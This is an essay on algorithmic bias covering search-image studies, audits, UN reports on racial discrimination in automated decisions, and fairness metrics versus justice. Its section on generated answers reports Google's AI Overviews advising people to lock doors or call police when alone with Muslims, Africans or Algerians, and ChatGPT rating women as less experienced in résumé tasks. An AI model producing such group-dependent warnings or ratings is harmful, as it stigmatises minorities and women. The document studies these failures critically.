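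The researchers in the three papers measured what pictures show and what volunteers believed or preferred shortly after seeing them. Claims that these effects add up over years, lead employers to pass over women, or extend to race are inferences. Nobody in these experiments saw degrading results about Black girls, and Noble's claim that such results harden people toward the group still lacks a direct test. The findings do make her claim more believable than it was in 2018. They also weaken the idea that advertising is the root of the problem, because Wikipedia carries no ads and its pictures were biased too.

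### Generated answers

On August 20, 2026, Tangermann and Christian reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* on how Google's AI Overviews responded when people typed that they were alone with someone. For "I'm alone with an African", the overview advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. The reporters got similar advice when they searched about Indians and several other nationalities.

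Bhaskar Mitra, an information retrieval researcher in Montreal, saw an Instagram post about the Google query "am alone with a muslim" and tried it himself. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), he writes that he got the same kind of Islamophobic answer, and that replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce it. He adds that other people had reported harmful answers for other religions and identities. He thinks results almost certainly vary with the place, the time and the user, and that Google may also pick at random among several likely answers from its language model.

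Mitra's test proves that the screenshot on Instagram was genuine and that Google gave such an answer to more than one person, but it is weak evidence that Google treats Muslims worse than Christians or Hindus. If the software attached a warning to 30 percent of these searches regardless of the group named, someone who tried three groups once each would have a 44 percent chance of getting a warning for exactly one of them, and might easily mistake that for prejudice against that group. With 100 searches per group, the share of warnings for each group would rarely fall outside 21 to 39 percent by chance, so a sizable real difference would be noticeable.

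There are still reasons to suspect a real difference. According to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, users reported warnings about people from India and South Africa, while the tool called being alone with people from mostly white Western countries a "normal social situation". A week later, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) described a similar contrast that had been widely covered in the French media. In October the state-supported Russian outlet Life.ru reported one between Belarusians and Avars, a mostly Muslim people of the Caucasus, in *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026). The reports describe similar contrasts in three countries, but people share the contrasts that shock them and ignore the rest, so the reports cannot show how large the difference is.

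Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and said the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group". The second statement is compatible with the accusation, because warnings can appear for every group but far more often for some. Islam Channel reports that the overview later changed and described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe". The new text also mentioned the controversy, so later runs of the query partly measured the effect of the news coverage.

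Complaints have also come from the political right. In July 2026, users objected that Google's AI overview answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, an American political adviser, called the response "peak woke". Google replied that the overview seemed to be "picking up particular web pages", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). This repeats the defense that search results mirror the web, although Google's own software wrote the overview.

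The defense may be partly true. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected a week of results in January 2026 for queries about two conspiracy theories and found that loaded wording produced notably different overviews. Most overviews debunked the theories, if only briefly. On "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents, 12.5 percent presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of the query could also explain the "alone with" answers, since a frightened person might well type those words and the web offers such people emergency advice. But it would not explain why the warning appears for an Algerian and not for a Frenchman, unless the pages that mention Algerians are more alarming.

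No systematic audit of AI Overviews by race or gender has turned up, but researchers have studied when Google shows them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all queries and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions, but much less often on politically sensitive subjects. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025 and found that Google sometimes generates an overview and then hides it. Google can evidently withhold an answer when it considers the subject too risky, which makes it harder to excuse the "alone with" answers as unavoidable.

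The baby-care audit also found no significant differences in the answers between locations. This does not contradict the Northwestern study, because there is less reason for advice on feeding an infant to vary from town to town than for a list of colleges. But it is a reason not to assume that Google's answers always depend on where the searcher lives.

In a 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues systematically tested ChatGPT for gender bias by having it write and assess résumés. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and it gave its highest ratings to older men. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, and it is unclear whether the newer ones do the same.

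### The limits of audits

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that researchers concentrate on a few platforms, on English, and on Western countries, especially the United States. A search engine may behave worse in a rarely audited language without the company or the public knowing. Urman and colleagues also found that audits often reduce race and gender to two categories each.

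Audits that measure race and gender separately are a poor fit for Noble's subject, which is Black women and girls rather than Black people or women in general. Suppose 40 percent of the results for Black girls were sexualized and none of those for Black boys, white girls or white boys. An audit that compared only Black with white children would find 20 percent against zero, and so would one that compared only girls with boys. Neither would show that all the sexualized results were for Black girls.

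Auditors often don't have even these categories, because platforms do not publish the race of their users. In *Targeted Ads*, Bui, Chang and McIlwain (2022) therefore used zip codes as a proxy for race when they studied ads for education, jobs and housing. Most zip codes are racially mixed, and they also differ in income and local businesses, so a difference in ads between two zip codes may have little to do with race. The researchers also start from the view that targeted ads are discriminatory "by design", and they call their results preliminary.

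Most audits run automated searches from browsers with no history. That makes comparisons fair, but it leaves out any tailoring of results to a particular person. Rönnback and colleagues cite several studies in which personalization changed ordinary results only a little. Those studies predate AI Overviews, and nobody outside Google can say whether the same is true of generated answers.

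## From search to automated decisions: fairness or justice?

Search results can shape what people believe about a group. Automated decision systems affect people more directly, because courts, hospitals and welfare offices use them to help decide who stays in jail before trial, who gets extra medical care and whose benefits to investigate. C2i2 entered the debate over these systems through human rights policy, convening a working group of experts with the Promise Institute for Human Rights at UCLA's law school. The group issued a report in June 2020. The report summarizes the experts' discussion and contains no new measurements, so the evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

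Much of that evidence is in a UN report from the same month, *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020). E. Tendayi Achiume was a UCLA law professor and the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. She credited input from expert meetings hosted by C2i2, the Promise Institute and an institute at the University of Geneva, along with research from Harvard and New York University, interviews and public submissions. She did not attribute particular points to the meetings, so nobody can measure C2i2's contribution. Noble's own influence is easier to see because Achiume cites *Algorithms of Oppression* among the studies showing that technology can worsen racial inequality, and again on the technology industry's lack of diversity.

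### How automated decisions discriminate

The working group was concerned about biased police records, which feed software for bail decisions and crime prediction. Suppose two districts each have 100 offenses a month, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 40 offenses there and 20 in the second. The first district then looks twice as dangerous, so software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep sending twice as many officers there, and nothing in the records will correct this. The Los Angeles Police Department used PredPol, which drew on ten years of crime data to predict where crimes would occur over the next 12 hours. Achiume describes such data as both a product and a cause of heavier surveillance in Black and Latino neighborhoods. The department has since suspended PredPol.

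Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables, such as postal code, can act as proxies for it. In health care, an American company's algorithm used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed. Its developers considered it "race-blind", but past spending partly reflects who could get care. The algorithm consistently gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, and doctors referred fewer of them for extra help. The designers could have chosen a better target, such as illness itself, so at least some proxy problems have technical remedies.

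The working group also criticized models built around an "ideal" person, which fail people who do not fit the designer's assumptions. India's Aadhaar identity system relies on fingerprint and iris scans, which some disabled people cannot provide. The law allows alternatives, but many enrollment centers have not trained their staff to use them. Ashwini K.P. (2024), Achiume's successor at the UN, reports in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* that students of African descent in the Netherlands have had to shine lights in their faces before examination software would recognize them.

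Opaque systems are harder to challenge because people cannot appeal a decision effectively without knowing what it was based on. For six months in 2016 and 2017, an Australian system known as "robo-debt" sent out about 20,000 letters a week demanding that people justify welfare payments. An investigation estimated that 20 to 40 percent of the letters were wrong, but the government still required recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Indigenous Australians receive welfare at higher rates than white Australians, and Achiume argues that they were therefore harmed most, though the estimate of wrong letters does not include a breakdown by race.

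Refugees may have even less power to object. The working group pointed out that they have no real choice about handing over biometric data such as fingerprints, because someone who depends on an agency for food or shelter can hardly refuse its conditions. A signed consent form therefore does little to justify collecting the data. Harm can also occur without hostility toward refugees. Achiume's later report on borders (UN, 2020) attributes some exclusion to the pursuit of "bureaucratic and humanitarian efficiency" without human rights safeguards.

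The working group's claim that no algorithm can be unbiased is true if "biased" means that human values went into the design, since somebody has to decide what to predict and which mistakes to tolerate. But that is equally true of a tax form, and bias in this sense is no reason to prefer one system to another. If "biased" means that the system treats some racial group worse, the claim is too strong. A lottery for school places gives every entrant the same chance, even if the rules about who may enter are unfair. Achiume cites a 2019 review of 189 face recognition algorithms, which found that many, though not all, were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. Anyone choosing one of these algorithms has good reason to care about that difference.

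### Discrimination as a structure

International law already covers more than deliberate racism. The UN's convention against racial discrimination forbids distinctions based on race that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing rights, so it covers rough equivalents of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Achiume adds structural discrimination, in which technologies and institutions combine to restrict a group's rights across many areas of life.

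Black people made up 78 percent of those listed in the Gangs Violence Matrix, a British police database, but 27 percent of those responsible for serious youth violence, by the police's own figures. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap is not an exact measure of bias, but it is large enough to need explaining. Police also shared the database with job centers, housing associations and schools. An officer's suspicion could therefore deprive someone of a job or a home, even if nobody at the job center or housing association was prejudiced. An audit of the housing association's decisions alone would miss the problem's origin in policing.

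Achiume concludes that better modeling will not "cure" this kind of discrimination, because its causes are political, social and economic. Her main recommendations to governments are to:

- assess the effects on racial equality before any public authority adopts a system, as a legal requirement and with the affected groups taking part in the design
- use only systems that outsiders can audit, and ban those whose risks are too high, as San Francisco did with its own agencies' use of face recognition
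- collect statistics broken down by race and ethnicity, with privacy protections and with people choosing their own category
- give minorities real decision-making power in the technology sector
- provide remedies to victims, including compensation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again.

She distrusts voluntary corporate ethics because a company's duties to shareholders tend to prevail when the stakes are high. The convention binds the states that have joined it, but a Special Rapporteur's recommendations are not binding, and companies are answerable mainly through national law. Some European Union countries prohibit collecting racial statistics, and Achiume wants those bans lifted. But her own examples, which include China's use of biometric records to track Uighurs, show why people might fear such data.

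By September 2020, 80 nongovernmental organizations and 55 individuals had signed a statement supporting the report, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of Racial Discrimination Exacerbated by Technology* (2020). C2i2's director of research, Stacy Wood, moderated a panel on border technology that built on the report, according to the Promise Institute for Human Rights' *Race, Tech & Borders*.

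### Later UN reports

Four years later, Ashwini K.P. found that governments had mostly not done what Achiume asked. She said regulation was still insufficient and paid too little attention to racial bias. She welcomed the European Union's AI Act but criticized its reported exceptions for border control and law enforcement, where much of the discrimination she describes occurs. Clinics at Harvard and Stanford supported her research, and she does not credit C2i2.

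Ashwini K.P.'s report sorts the causes of discrimination into flawed data, flawed design, deliberate misuse and lack of accountability. Flawed design can cause discrimination even when the data is complete and accurate. For example, a sentencing tool designed to minimize new offenses may learn that long sentences "work" because people cannot reoffend while in prison, and recommend longer ones. Her recommendations include appeals with human review and testing systems for bias against set thresholds before they are used.

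UN experts disagree about whether technology is inherently biased. Achiume wrote that technology "is never neutral", and Ashwini K.P. quoted her with approval. The UN Human Rights Council's *Fulfilling the economic, social and cultural rights of people of African descent* (2024), written by a group of experts on people of African descent, calls AI "fundamentally neutral" and traces bias to the people who design and use it. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the report also calls for regulation, human oversight and published tests for racial bias. This suggests that the case for regulating AI does not depend on the claim that no technology is neutral.

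### Le Bui and Noble's case against fairness

In July 2020, Le Bui and Noble (2020), in *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned the effort to make AI fair. They published the chapter under their own names rather than the center's. Its abstract outlines an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Universities and companies have invested heavily in AI fairness and ethics, but it is doubtful that these remedies solve the problems that prompted them.
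2. Data have no neutral state, so no system can count as unbiased or fair by comparison with one.
3. Digital systems rest on overlapping inequalities of power and help elites accumulate capital.
4. AI ethics therefore has to deal with power, and needs a framework of justice to do so.

The doubt about remedies is the best supported of these claims. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of none that have let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested a video interview tool called Retorio, adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised the candidate's score. Such a tool could score every racial group equally and still be useless for predicting job performance.

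The claim about neutral data has the same ambiguity as the working group's claim about unbiased algorithms. It also creates a difficulty for the critics, because if no comparison could show that a system is fair, it is hard to see how one could show that it is unfair to Black people in particular. Le Bui and Noble's conclusion can rest on the weaker premise that a system can pass a reasonable test of fairness and still do an injustice. Hanna (2021) makes this point in *Serving Two Masters*, saying that outcomes can be fair without being just.

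### Why fairness metrics conflict

A hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of a fairness metric. A court uses a tool that flags people at risk of rearrest, and applies it to 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 100 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
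| Share of rearrests caught | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 16.7% | 6.25% |

The tool performs identically for both groups on two metrics. A flagged person has a 75 percent chance of rearrest in either group, and the tool catches three quarters of rearrests in both. But the false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who were flagged anyway, is 100 out of 600 in group A and 50 out of 800 in group B. Someone who is never rearrested is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

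This conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that police rearrest, known as the base rate, *c* the share of flags that are correct, and *r* the share of rearrests that the tool catches. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *r* × *p* × *N*. For every correct flag there are (1 − *c*)/*c* mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who were not rearrested gives

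false positive rate = *r* × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *r* and *c* are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ. This ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for group A and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for group B. The false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the tool makes no mistaken flags or catches nobody. The court could equalize the rates by flagging about 83 more people in group B who would not be rearrested. Only 53 percent of flags in group B would then be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off.

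A well-known dispute over the American risk tool COMPAS involved two fairness metrics. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. However, COMPAS satisfied another metric, calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. In *Fairness*, Vredenburgh (2022) finds calibration compelling because it treats like cases alike. A judge reading a score has reason to want calibration, but a defendant who would never have been rearrested has reason to care more about false positives.

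### What the metrics leave out

The table records arrests, not crimes. Suppose 500 people in each group reoffend, and police catch 400 in group A but only 200 in group B because they patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily. Now suppose instead that 400 people in group A and 200 in group B reoffend, and police catch them all. These situations call for different responses, but the table is identical in both, so no one could distinguish them using a fairness metric calculated from it. That would take evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys that ask people about offenses, including those the police never discovered.

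A metric also cannot settle whether the court should use the tool at all. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Jailing people for what they might do would still be open to objection, because it punishes them before any crime and may leave them unable to challenge the prediction. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Hypothetical choices measure the harm of jail only roughly, but most comparisons of algorithms with judges leave that harm out.

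A court that flagged people by tossing a coin would also pass two common tests of fairness, but nobody should go to jail because of a coin toss. On average, the court would flag half the people in each group who were later rearrested, and its false positive rate would be 50 percent in each group.

The disagreement is partly about what "fairness" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the word has several moral meanings in this literature, including distributive justice. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that fairness is the absence of arbitrariness. By that standard, a hiring tool that gives applicants higher scores for bookshelves is unfair to everyone it scores. Le Bui and Noble's objection is most convincing against people who reduce fairness to a statistical comparison between groups.

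### Rawls and Young

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) begins with Le Bui and Noble's complaint and tries to supply the framework they found missing. Gabriel, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, agrees with them that the morality of an algorithm depends on the social system around it. He takes his principles from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. Rawls applied those rules to a society's "basic structure", the major institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. Gabriel argues that AI now helps run those institutions, so the same principles apply to it.

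Rawls's publicity condition would require the court in the example to explain its tool in plain language and justify it with a public reason, not just a vendor's interest in selling it. The principle of equal basic liberties would forbid the court from applying the rules unevenly by race. Fair equality of opportunity requires more than ignoring race when making a decision, because people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. The difference principle allows inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off, so the court would have to compare the tool with other designs to see which is best for them.

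This is a real answer to Le Bui and Noble, because it gives grounds for rejecting a tool even when its metrics are perfect. It does less to address their concern with power, because someone must still enforce principles of justice against the companies and agencies that own the systems. It also leaves the conflict in the example unresolved. Gabriel concedes that treating individuals consistently may conflict with securing similar outcomes for groups. If the court uses one risk threshold for everyone, it will flag more of group A, and if it uses two, it will treat people with the same predicted risk differently.

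Gabriel finds it harder to apply principles of justice to search engines than to courts. He thinks search engines probably affect people's lives deeply enough for the principles to apply. Rawls's other reason for regulating an institution is that it helps keep the distribution of wealth and opportunity fair over time, and Gabriel is less sure that search engines do this. He calls the attempt to extend the principles this far "somewhat inconclusive". A Rawlsian can therefore object more confidently to an unjust bail tool than to the page of search results that started Noble's research.

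The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that structural injustice arises when many people and institutions, mostly acting within accepted rules, together leave some groups disadvantaged. Police may patrol according to the records, the developer may train the tool on the best data available, and the judge may read the score in good faith, yet group A ends up with more people in jail. Young separates blame for the past from responsibility for the future, so in her view those who take part in the process should help change it even if none of them is guilty.

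Young's account suits algorithmic oppression well because Noble, like Young, cares more about outcomes than intentions. It fits less well with Noble's comparison of technology companies to an oil company cleaning up its spill, which assumes a single polluter. People can also easily leave a responsibility to others when everyone shares it. Achiume's human rights approach has the advantage of assigning definite duties to governments.

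### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of fairness metrics can point out that unaided human decisions are often worse. Narayanan, although critical of the field, cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions guided bail decisions. The simulation suggested that crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Rejecting every imperfect algorithm would mean giving up such gains, some of which would benefit Black defendants.

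Real courts may not behave like the simulation. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the assessments were no more racially biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the algorithm alone would not have found this, but a comparison of bail decisions by race and county could, which is a reason to measure more of the system.

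UN critics of the idea that technology is neutral also need measurement. Without the statistics by race that Achiume asks for, governments could not show that a welfare system or police database was harming a minority. Numerical limits are also easier to enforce than a general demand for justice, because a regulator can check whether a company exceeds them. Public pressure over measured or suspected bias has brought some changes. Amazon dropped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods.

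Some philosophers look for a position between perfecting metrics and rebuilding society. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that predictive models themselves have to meet standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions people make with them. Engineers would be responsible for meeting the standards for models but should be wary of trying to bring about a just society by technical means. This gives engineers a manageable task, but other people would have to address the policing in the example.

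Narayanan would treat metrics as "at best diagnostics", warning signs that something may be wrong with the whole decision process, and would study the institution as well as its software. He would also give people better ways to appeal, though these require human staff and so reduce the savings that made automation attractive. His disagreement with much of the fairness movement is as much political as technical. According to a 2016 investigation, a white resident's chance of living in a neighborhood with free same-day delivery from Amazon was more than double a Black resident's. Amazon said it had chosen the neighborhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he does not think a formula can determine how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should have to remedy. He would leave that to democratic politics, and he warns that redistribution remains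 unpopular with Americans.
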